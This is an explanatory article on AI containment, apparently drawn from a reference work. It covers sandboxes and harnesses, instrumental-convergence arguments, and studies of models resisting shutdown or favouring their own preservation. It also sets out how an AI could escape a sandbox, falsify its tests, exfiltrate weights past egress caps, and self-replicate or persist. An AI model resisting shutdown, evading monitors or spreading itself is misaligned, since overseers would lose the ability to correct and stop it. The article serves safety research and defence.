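# The AI Containment Problem: Keeping a Powerful System from Spreading or Disabling Its Safeguards

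## What does it mean to contain an AI system?

AI containment is the practice of building barriers around an AI system so that it cannot affect anything outside the environment its operators have given it, or tamper with the tests, logs and off-switches they rely on while studying it. Older terms for this are "boxing" and "confinement". For decades, containment was mostly a thought experiment, because few AI programs could do more than display output on a screen. Then developers began connecting AI models to command lines and browsers, and in 2026 AI agents under test reached and attacked real organisations' computer systems.

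*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) defines a contained system as one that has no unauthorised effect on its surroundings and whose testers can trust what they observe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at about the human level on most cognitive tasks.

Containment also means keeping a system from disabling its safeguards. A system that cannot send any data out of the laboratory might still be able to edit the file that holds its test scores. Researchers who trusted those scores could then judge the system safe and connect it to the internet themselves. An air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all outside networks, would not prevent this. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) objects to relying on an air gap because a disconnected system may still be able to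 falsify its tests, interfere with the monitoring, or alter the hardware so that some part of it persists after the experiment.

The 2016 paper addresses the danger from accidents and defects. A careful team will test a new system before using it, but if the system is as capable as a person, the test itself may be dangerous because that is when the system first runs.

### Why an off-switch is not enough

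Many people's first reply is that someone can always switch the system off. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump said roughly the same in September 2026, when he said that we "always have something to stop them".

A team might give an AI system a programming task in the evening and go home. Within minutes, the system finds an unguarded route to the internet and places a small program on a rented server. It then completes the task correctly, so the engineer who checks the result the next morning sees nothing wrong. The off-switch works throughout, but nobody has a reason to press it until someone notices the odd traffic three days later. Pressing it then stops the original system but leaves the program on the rented server running.

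People used the off-switch too late, and it did not stop everything it needed to. The delay happened because people press an off-switch in response to evidence, so its usefulness depends on monitoring that detects a problem in time.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied the crudest way to stop an AI system, cutting its electricity. They concluded that if a system escaped its deployer's control in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could legally cut its power quickly. Officials would first have to find the computers. On-site backup power might then keep them running, as it did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the firms involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. These obstacles apply even in the case where a shutdown would be most useful,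 when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. The study is about shutdowns forced by governments. A developer can stop its own servers much faster, provided that the system is still on them and the developer knows it should be stopped.

### The parts of a running system

To see where barriers can go, it helps to know what there is to put them around.

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and produces more of it. Its weights are the file of numbers that makes up the function after training. An operator runs the model by loading that file into the memory of specialised chips, and anyone else with the file and enough computing power can do the same. By itself, a model only produces output. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called a harness, connects it to tools such as a command line or a browser and runs it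 in a loop, so that it takes many steps towards a goal on its own.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. Every program runs with privileges, which are permissions to do things such as read particular files, use a device or open a network connection. A sensible administrator grants a program only the privileges its job requires. A sandbox takes this further by running untrusted code in a restricted environment, where it cannot reach the rest of the machine or the network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, uses sandboxes to observe a model's capabilities without risking real-world harm, as its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains.

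Some sandboxes isolate code more strongly than others. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one, with its own operating system and limited access to the hardware. A software container is lighter. It is a packaged program that shares the core of its host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may be enough to let code out. Programmers usually shorten "software container" to "container", but in writing on AI containment, "container" means the whole arrangement of software, hardware and rules.

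A network boundary surrounds the machines. It is the set of devices and rules that control which other computers they may contact. The main concern there is outbound access, which is any route by which a program inside can send data out, directly or through another service. A sandbox with no internet connection may still be able to connect to an in-house server that has one. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a guide to the institute's own testing software, rates isolation on three separate scales, so a setup can be strong on one and weak on another. The scales cover which tools the model may use, how well the host machine resists a breakout, and what the sandbox can reach over the network.

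All these barriers are software or hardware designed by people, so they contain mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the design forbids, and a "zero-day" is a vulnerability that the makers don't yet know about. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of known flaws and found critical vulnerabilities from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtual-machine product they looked at. New ones were being found fast enough to suggest that many more remained.

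### Following one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a faulty program, and the next step is to run the program's tests.

The harness sends a text record of the work so far to the servers that hold the model's weights. The model produces a short piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool, such as the command line, and the input for it, such as the command that starts the tests. This request is only text until another program acts on it. The harness reads the request and, if the rules allow it, passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the result as text. The harness adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model, which produces the next request. A long task may repeat this loop many hundreds of times.

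In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026), Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen describe a commercial version of the loop. Their sandbox has a deliberately narrow interface that accepts a tool's name and an input and returns a string of text. Inspect, AISI's testing software, follows the same design. AISI's manual page *Sandboxing* explains that the main testing program handles the tool call, while the tool's work, such as running a shell command, can take place in a separate, isolated environment.

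A model's weights and the agent's workspace usually sit on different computers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that the model can start reasoning before any software container exists, which it could hardly do if its weights were inside one. But a hobbyist who downloads a freely available model may run everything on one machine, and an agent that helps engineers train or serve models may have legitimate access to computers that hold weights.

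Anthropic's engineers first put the harness, the log and the sandbox in a single software container, so code written by the model ran beside the credentials (the digital keys that open other services). They later moved the keys out of the sandbox's reach. They chose not to rely on issuing keys with narrower powers, because that assumes there are things the model can't do with a limited key, and models keep improving. For many services, a separate program now fetches the key from a vault and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the harness handles the key. The engineers also moved the log out of the container, so a crash in the sandbox no longer destroys the record of what happened there.

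Security was only one reason for the change. The old design was also hard to repair and slow to start. After the change, the median wait for a first response fell by roughly 60%. Barriers usually slow systems down, so this speedup was an exception, and it probably helps explain why the new layout has become popular.

The narrow opening could still let an attack through, because the sandbox returns text to the harness at every step and the agent's code can influence that text. AISI acknowledges that sandboxed agents might in future use this kind of route to attack Inspect itself.

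### Two things to contain: the weights and the actions

Because the model and its workspace are apart, "escape" can mean two quite different events.

In one of them, an agent acts outside its containment while the model stays on the developer's servers. For example, the agent might break out of its sandbox and start running commands on somebody else's machine. It still needs the model for each further decision, so the developer can stop it by cutting off access to the model. That will not undo what the agent has already done or stop any ordinary program it has left behind, since such a program runs without the model.

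In the other case, a copy of the model's weights leaves the developer's systems. Whoever or whatever holds the copy can then run the model on any sufficiently powerful hardware, where the developer cannot log its activity, limit it or shut it down.

Stolen credentials are an intermediate case. Anthropic's engineers point out that an attacker who obtained the keys in their old design could have started new, unrestricted sessions and delegated work to them. The model would have done unauthorised work while its weights stayed on the company's own computers.

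Guarding weights is also a different kind of job from guarding actions. Weights are a large file that rarely needs to be moved, so a developer can forbid nearly all traffic from the machines that hold them and treat any exception as suspicious. People use agents to take actions, so a developer can't forbid all of them. The barrier has to sort permitted actions from forbidden ones thousands of times a day, often when the two look alike. An organisation could guard weights well and actions badly, and a report that an AI system "escaped" means little unless it specifies whether the weights were copied out or a forbidden action got past the barrier.

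### Alignment, misuse and theft

Three neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with containment.

Containment limits what an AI system can do, whatever its aims are. Alignment means making the system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Babcock and colleagues describe two properties an aligned system might have. It would have learned what people value and would act on it, and it would help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not resist them. They write that a system with both properties would not need containing, but that, judging by experience with software, developers are very unlikely to get this right the first time.

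Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, treats containment and alignment as separate and permanent duties. In his view, a superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field) would need both "constantly, in perpetuity", as Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* puts it. In January 2026, the news site LatestLY reported that he advised putting containment before full alignment. The two duties can conflict, because a system needs information about people to learn their values, and the same information would help it manipulate them.

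Preventing misuse means stopping customers from using a system for harm, such as writing malicious software. In these cases the threat comes from the user, and the system does what it is asked. Misuse prevention overlaps with containment in prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox protects them whether the harmful command came from the model or the outsider.

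Protecting weights from human thieves is conventional security against spies, criminals and disloyal staff. It overlaps with containment because limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights hinders both a thief and a model trying to escape. Babcock and colleagues also count espionage and deliberate release by an employee among the ways a container could fail.

Most writers use "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably. But the glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) reserves "confinement" for restrictions built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions, and extends "containment" to measures in the rest of the world, including enforcement.

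### Where the idea came from

The containment problem is older than the worry about AI. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program written by someone else. The program needs the data to do its job, and the problem is how the customer can make sure that it does not pass the data on to the program's owner.

Blocking files and messages does not stop every leak. Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, noticed that the program could encode the data in the bill it sends, since the owner must see the bill. It could also open and close a file in a pattern, which a second program could read bit by bit by repeatedly checking whether the file was locked. It could even vary how hard it worked the machine and let an accomplice watch the slowdowns. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, meaning channels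 not intended to carry information at all. He observed that a suitable code will get a message through however faint the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson thought it impractical. The alternatives were to list and block every channel or, with less effort, to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that even a strict limit may not limit the harm if the program is capable enough to choose what to leak, because a single bit can carry the most damaging fact in the file.

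Lampson's untrustworthy program was a tool of its owner, but writers on AI applied confinement to systems that could think for themselves. Eric Drexler had proposed that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them and examining their results. In response, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and novelist, called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. (At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner.) He argued that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The argument depends on the masters continuing to ask for advice and act on it. It applies to using a superhuman system's output, and is much weaker as an objection to a short test of a system that thinks no faster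 than its testers.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to show the same weakness through role-play. He played a boxed AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours and would win $10 in the March session, or $20 in the July one, for not opening the box. Others took the two sessions as a sign that people are the weak point of any container, although Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and kept the conversations secret.

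In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers called the ideal of perfect containment a "leakproof" singularity: people would first create advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could get out. He also pointed out that perfect containment is impossible or at least pointless, because people can't learn anything from the simulated world without observing it, and observing it lets information out.

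In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) formally defined the problem and proposed a protocol for safer confinement that might delay harm. His later essay, *The AI containment problem*, traced the problem to Lampson and gave an updated example of a covert channel, in which an AI system that controlled a processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. Yampolskiy considered secure long-term confinement unlikely, but thought that attempting it may give researchers more time.

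The 2016 paper set out six requirements for a container. The 2017 paper divided the work into seven parts: working out what the system might try, trading security against ease of use, choosing mechanisms, deciding what information to keep from the system, preparing the staff, designing tripwires (checks that halt the system or alert people when it does something it should not), and making sure that one broken barrier does not bring down the rest. The questions also became much more specific, such as whether sandboxing tools built for one computer can cover a whole cluster, and what to do about graphics chips, whose driver software is complicated and needs deep access to the hardware. Engineers could work on these questions, which philosophers could not settle, by building something and trying to break it. Babcock and colleagues reported that "essentially no work" existed on the technical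 side of containment, which involves keeping a system from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet.

They did not claim to refute Vinge. They agreed that "containment is not a long-term solution for AI safety" and offered it as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust properties of their own. This is a lower bar than in the philosophical debate, where a box must hold a superintelligence forever. A container for testing only has to hold the system being tested until the tests end, and keep the results trustworthy.

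## Why would an AI system try to get out or disable its safety measures?

Containment costs money and slows research, so its advocates should give some reason to think that the system would resist it. The best-known argument starts from the fact that some things are useful for almost any purpose. It applies even if the system has no malice, consciousness or fear of death.

In March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to explain why an AI system might resist control without being designed to (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Suppose the robot's designers ask it only to play chess, and it takes whichever actions it predicts will win the most games. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire some, regardless of who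 owns it. And it has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, because it would then stop winning chess games.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, defines a drive as a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". So the claim is about what happens by default, and designers may be able to counteract these drives. In the talk, Omohundro said that if a restriction stands in the way of a system's goals, the system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve".

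The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its general form in 2012 and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the usual candidates: preserving itself, keeping its current goals, improving its thinking, improving its technology and gaining more resources.

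*The AGI Containment Problem* applies this to a system in a laboratory and infers five subgoals:

- A system that knows it exists and has goals would want systems like itself to go on existing.
- If it knows it is under test, it would want to pass, even if the test is for a property it lacks.
- It would also want control of the test environment, for information and leverage.
- If it knows or guesses that there is an outside world, it would want influence there, for instance by copying itself to other computers.
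- It would want to find any security flaws that make these things possible.

The paper predicts that many systems, though "certainly not all", will have these subgoals. The subgoal of passing is the most awkward for researchers because safe and unsafe systems would both have it.

### The Super Mario example

The same paper imagines a system as capable as one of the smartest people, trained to play Super Mario Brothers with a high score as its only objective. It begins by running and jumping, then finds effects that a programmer would call bugs. To the system they are part of the world, and it explores them like everything else. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and even to run their own code inside the game. By running its own code, the system could set its score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number the game's score field can hold.

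It might stop there. But the software that passes the score from the simulated console to the AI system may store it in a larger format, which would allow higher scores. To reach those scores, the system looks for flaws in the simulated console and uses them to run code on the host computer. It has now broken out of two restricted environments, and its score has risen enormously each time. It is running on a server, where it might discover the internet, human beings, and other games of Mario with low scores. The paper says that what it does next "could be harmless, or quite problematic".

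The system doesn't need to dislike anyone, or even to know that it has crossed a boundary. The designers see a difference between playing well and attacking the host, but the score doesn't record that difference.

The example makes strong assumptions. Score is the system's only aim, so nothing it has learned counts against breaking the console, and it can find every flaw it needs. The last step also requires a change of aim. Other people's games are irrelevant to a system that maximises only its own score, although it might have a reason to protect that score. Omohundro made a similar distinction for the chess robot. If its goal is a high number in the register that counts its wins, it can simply raise the number, but if its goal is to win games, raising the number achieves nothing.

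*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) raises a more basic objection, that a game program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of an ordinary chess program, whose search cannot include unplugging its opponent. But the argument is less reassuring about an agent with a command line, because its possible moves include anything the machine permits.

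### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used mathematics instead of stories in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. They asked what share of reward functions make staying switched on part of the best possible behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can end up in any of four states and stay there forever, and one of the four is "off". Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the largest reward in 6 of them. An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18. Although nothing in the rewards favours survival, the agent avoids shutdown in most cases because three of the four states leave it on.

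The general theorem applies to environments with this kind of symmetry, where the options after one action include a copy of those after another. In these environments, at least half of the rearrangements of every reward function favour keeping more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the bound to three quarters for a toy environment from the earlier paper. It also suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million makes dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

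Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the best total reward the agent can expect from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

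These results describe perfect agents, which training does not produce. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that trained systems need not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the analysis to cruder ways of choosing. Counting reward functions also doesn't show which one a system will learn. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to address this by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this assumption implausible because AI systems apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

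In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to press their shutdown button or prevent it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still prefer to drop it once its owner tells it to. A request to shut down tells an agent that people expect harm if it continues, and an agent that gives any weight to their judgement may prefer to stop. This reply works only if the system does give weight to human judgement, which is part of what researchers want to test.

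### From useful to likely

Most of the philosophical dispute over Bostrom's thesis is about whether agents will pursue power because it would help with many goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent has many goals at once, and some rule out actions that would serve other goals. The claim that an agent would seek enough power to disempower humanity needs still further argument.

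In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are picked at random and who acts rationally on them. Gallow finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later, but considers this weak support at best for the prediction that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on the standard list of instrumental goals, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

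Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, objects at an earlier point. In his view intelligence brings no drive to survive. People have one because evolution gave it to them, and engineers don't have to give it to machines. This is a good answer to anyone who imagines that a clever enough program will start to fear death. It does not answer the chess robot, which has no drive to survive and avoids the off-switch only for the sake of chess. LeCun and his colleague Anthony Zador debated the point with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio in 2019, and TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complained that both sides had missed the real question: how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to do it. (TurnTrout is Turner's pen name.)

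Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* compares AI development to the domestication of animals, with developers keeping the obedient and friendly systems. Developers do select for obedience, but they also select for finishing difficult tasks, and the two can conflict.

Turner himself now stresses how much the conclusion depends on the system. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he writes that the world determines which plans are possible and how much success a safe plan gives up, but how the AI system chooses among plans determines whether it accepts that loss. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) likewise treats the thesis as conditional and says that the critics have changed "the empirical burden", meaning that someone has to check empirically whether the thesis holds.

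People can build containers without first settling whether the drives thesis is true. Babcock and colleagues adopt it as a starting point and note that, if it is false, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem could be. However, a container built for the worst case is expensive and tiresome to use.

### What happens when people ask a model to stop

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that moving on to the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

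Telling the models to comply with a shutdown cut their rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A clearer instruction to comply even at the expense of the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate dropped to 2% only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. The resistance that persisted despite instructions to comply therefore came mostly from one model out of thirteen, and none of the runs involved any real harm.

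In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team then ran a similar test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure that counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save answers first. In 1,000 runs per condition, Gemini complied 7% of the time under the original instructions and 84% of the time when the prompt warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. It complied every time once the prompt said that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply. Compliance stayed at 100% even when the model was told that its operators would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. It was also 100% when the shutdown request came after the maths was finished.

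The team concluded that the models had received two conflicting orders and misjudged which took priority. It also found that in its written reasoning, Gemini often considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Gemini did so in 33% of the failures under the original instructions and in 89% of the rarer failures after a warning. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but said this test was too noisy to measure one.

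A commenter on the post thought this conceded the main point, arguing that a model that works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing, and acts on that, is reasoning exactly as Omohundro described. An explicit order outweighs that reasoning only in that one situation. One of the researchers replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt is very different from one it carries between contexts, because operators can attach limits to a goal they supply themselves. The commenter was not persuaded, since a system could rediscover the value of staying on each time it received a new task. They disagree about whether written limits will keep working as systems become more capable and tasks get longer, which a test on short maths problems cannot settle.

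Newer tests cover more realistic work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing programming tasks and observed what seven models did next. It ran 63,000 tests with six wordings of the request. In the main runs, the models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the real operator. The overall failure rate was 0.8% on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on conversations with real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had failure rates of at most 0.3% on all three.

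The rates changed sharply without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. The right response to these requests was to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, where failures were most common.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request, no check |
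|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5's rate fell from 23% to zero when it could check who was asking, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance was distrust of an unsigned message. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to comply in the middle column, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. That is a security weakness, because anyone able to put a text file in front of the model could shut it down.

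Doubt about whether a request is genuine does not explain all of the failures. In the tests built on developers' conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common reason the models gave in those tests was that the task came first (25.8%). On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%), although few of those responses had used the check. In one run, Kimi K3 received an order to stop because its budget was nearly spent, and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". However, the reasons models give are weak evidence of what caused the failures, and on the third set of tasks, about half of the failures came with no stated reason.

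Biyani and colleagues measured only what a model does after it receives a request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. All the goals in the tests also came from the prompt, so the results do not show whether a model has aims of its own.

Two other studies come closer to that question. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave seven frontier models ordinary system administration work and found signs of power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks. The rate is low, but an agent that carries out thousands of tasks a day would reach such cases often. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models judge a proposal to replace an AI system with a better one differently when they are the system being replaced. Most did, especially when the replacement was only slightly better. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the lowest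 rate of bias, 3.5%, and also scored well on a hard science test, so the bias is not an inevitable result of capability. However, these were judgements in text, and a model that argues against its own replacement might not act to prevent it.

### Three causes of a breach

A system can breach its containment because it has a goal of its own, because it pursues an assigned task too persistently, or because it is mistaken about what is real or allowed.

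A system might have a goal of its own, which it brings to every task whatever its instructions. This possibility worries Bostrom most, but so far it has the least evidence. The closest evidence may be a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models learned that a fictional company was about to replace them. Most took harmful action to prevent it, even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would have had the same aims, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Even there, Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes: a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up. If a system did have a goal of its own, clearer instructions would not remove it, and good behaviour in tests would prove little, because the system would have a reason to pass.

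A system can be over-persistent without having a lasting goal. When a barrier blocks the task a user has assigned, the system treats getting past the barrier as part of the task. The Mario player is one example, and the models that confirmed a shutdown request and kept working are another. Clear priorities and explicit permission to give up both help a lot. Permission matters most when a task is impossible, as in the OpenAI case of 2026. But nobody can list every barrier in advance, and developers train agents to keep trying.

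A system acting on a false belief might have stayed within its limits if it had understood its situation. It may mistake a real shutdown notice for a puzzle, a genuine order for a forgery, or a real company's server for part of an exercise. Better information can correct the mistake, as the signature check did for Fable 5. But researchers often test models in invented situations, so a model that suspects it is being tested will often be right, and researchers can't simply train it not to suspect this.

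The causes can combine, and they may look identical in a network log. A container has to stop the forbidden action whatever the cause, but afterwards the operators need to know the cause to predict what the system might do next. A system that believes it is in an exercise has no reason to hide its actions, so the logs will probably show what it did. If it has a goal of its own, the logs are one of the first things it would have reason to change.

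## What would it take for an AI system to spread over the internet?

A system that got past its container would still need somewhere to run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the application code (such as the harness) and the runtime environment, meaning the supporting software the model needs to run. An agent that only uploads its weights to a storage service has made a backup, which can't run until someone or something loads it onto suitable chips.

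### The steps of self-replication

To spread, an AI system has to copy its weights out, obtain computing power elsewhere, install itself there, pay for the machines or go unnoticed on them, and keep some copies running when people start removing them.

Copying the weights of a commercial model is difficult because an agent would have to break into the well-guarded machines that hold them and then send out a very large file. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can skip this step because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

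Computing power is scarce because large models need graphics chips (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the weights. An agent could rent a machine with such chips, which takes money, an account and often an identity check. It could also break into one, but it would have to find one that accepts connections from the internet and has a flaw the agent can exploit.

Many test runs have failed at installation, although it sounds routine. The whole file has to arrive, the supporting software has to be compatible with the new machine, and the agent has to do all this with the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

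The machine then costs money for as long as the copy runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for the two chips that run a mid-sized open-weight model at $5 to $8 an hour, or about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A copy that rented its own chips would have to earn that much. A copy on a hijacked machine would have to hide from an owner who bought expensive chips to use them. Criminals do manage this with "cryptojacking", secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) treats cryptojacking as a precedent for what AI agents might do.

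The last difficulty is avoiding removal, because owners wipe infected machines, providers close accounts, and software makers repair the flaws that let an intruder in. Babcock and colleagues warned that a system might hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, where they could survive even if all other software were reinstalled. The memory that holds firmware is usually far too small for the weights of a large model, so a more realistic threat is a small hidden program that fetches a full copy later.

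### Spreading without moving the weights

An agent whose model stays on the developer's servers can do serious harm without completing any of these steps. This is apparently what happened in the 2026 incidents, since nobody reported that any weights had left the servers.

Agents can also multiply without copying their own weights. Crawley and Tanaka list two ways. Agents could steal API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and run more agents on the victim's account. They could also break into other people's computers and install an open-weight model there.

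These routes differ in who can stop the new agents. A developer can stop every agent that depends on a stolen key by canceling the key. Agents running on an open-weight model don't need a key, so people would have to find and clean each machine. The same is true if a developer's own weights get out, but those copies would probably be much more capable. An agent that installs somebody else's model has not strictly replicated itself, but it can pass on its instructions, and the new agent may continue the same task.

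### How long the weights take to leave

The size of a weights file gives the defender an advantage because a large file takes a long time to transfer. Transferring a one-terabyte file takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

| File | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter of its size | 7 hours | 29 days |
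| 119 gigabytes (the larger open-weight model that Air and colleagues used) | 3.3 hours | 14 days |

For this reason, some developers cap the rate at which data can leave the servers that hold weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outbound traffic) as one of more than 100 security measures for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Another measure required two people to authorise any access to the weights. The measures were mainly meant to stop humans from stealing the weights.

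Slowing a transfer only helps if someone notices it before it finishes. Anthropic's security systems monitor for unusual outbound traffic and can block it, and the cap gives them time to do so. The company expected eventually to set the cap so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before being detected. It also found that imposing the limits forced its staff to learn how data left its systems, which improved detection generally.

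The cap can't be zero, because the servers that run a model have to send its answers to customers. It has to apply to total traffic, or an intruder could send pieces of the file by several routes at once. Compression also helps the intruder, as the table shows, though rounding the weights too coarsely makes the model worse.

A cap on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights does not prevent harmful actions that need few bytes. Even at 100 kilobytes a second, a long novel's worth of text can get out every ten seconds. A stolen password is perhaps 20 bytes long, and a command that deletes a company's database may fit on one line. Such commands usually come from the agent's workspace, which the cap does not cover.

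### Early tests and RepliBench

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed a "self-replicating red line". However, the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, and the models already controlled the machines they used. They did not have to get past any outbound control, obtain a new computer or hide from anyone. The study is best read as an early demonstration of the installation step. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 follow-up in which a fairly small open-weight model succeeded 70% of the time when it already had access to the target machine.

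RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests the steps separately, with 20 evaluations in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. In one task the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it must buy computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%.

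Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on the new machines and keep their access. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, which a system would have to complete in sequence without being noticed. A system with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would pass all four only 13% of the time. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

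### Breaking in and copying in one run

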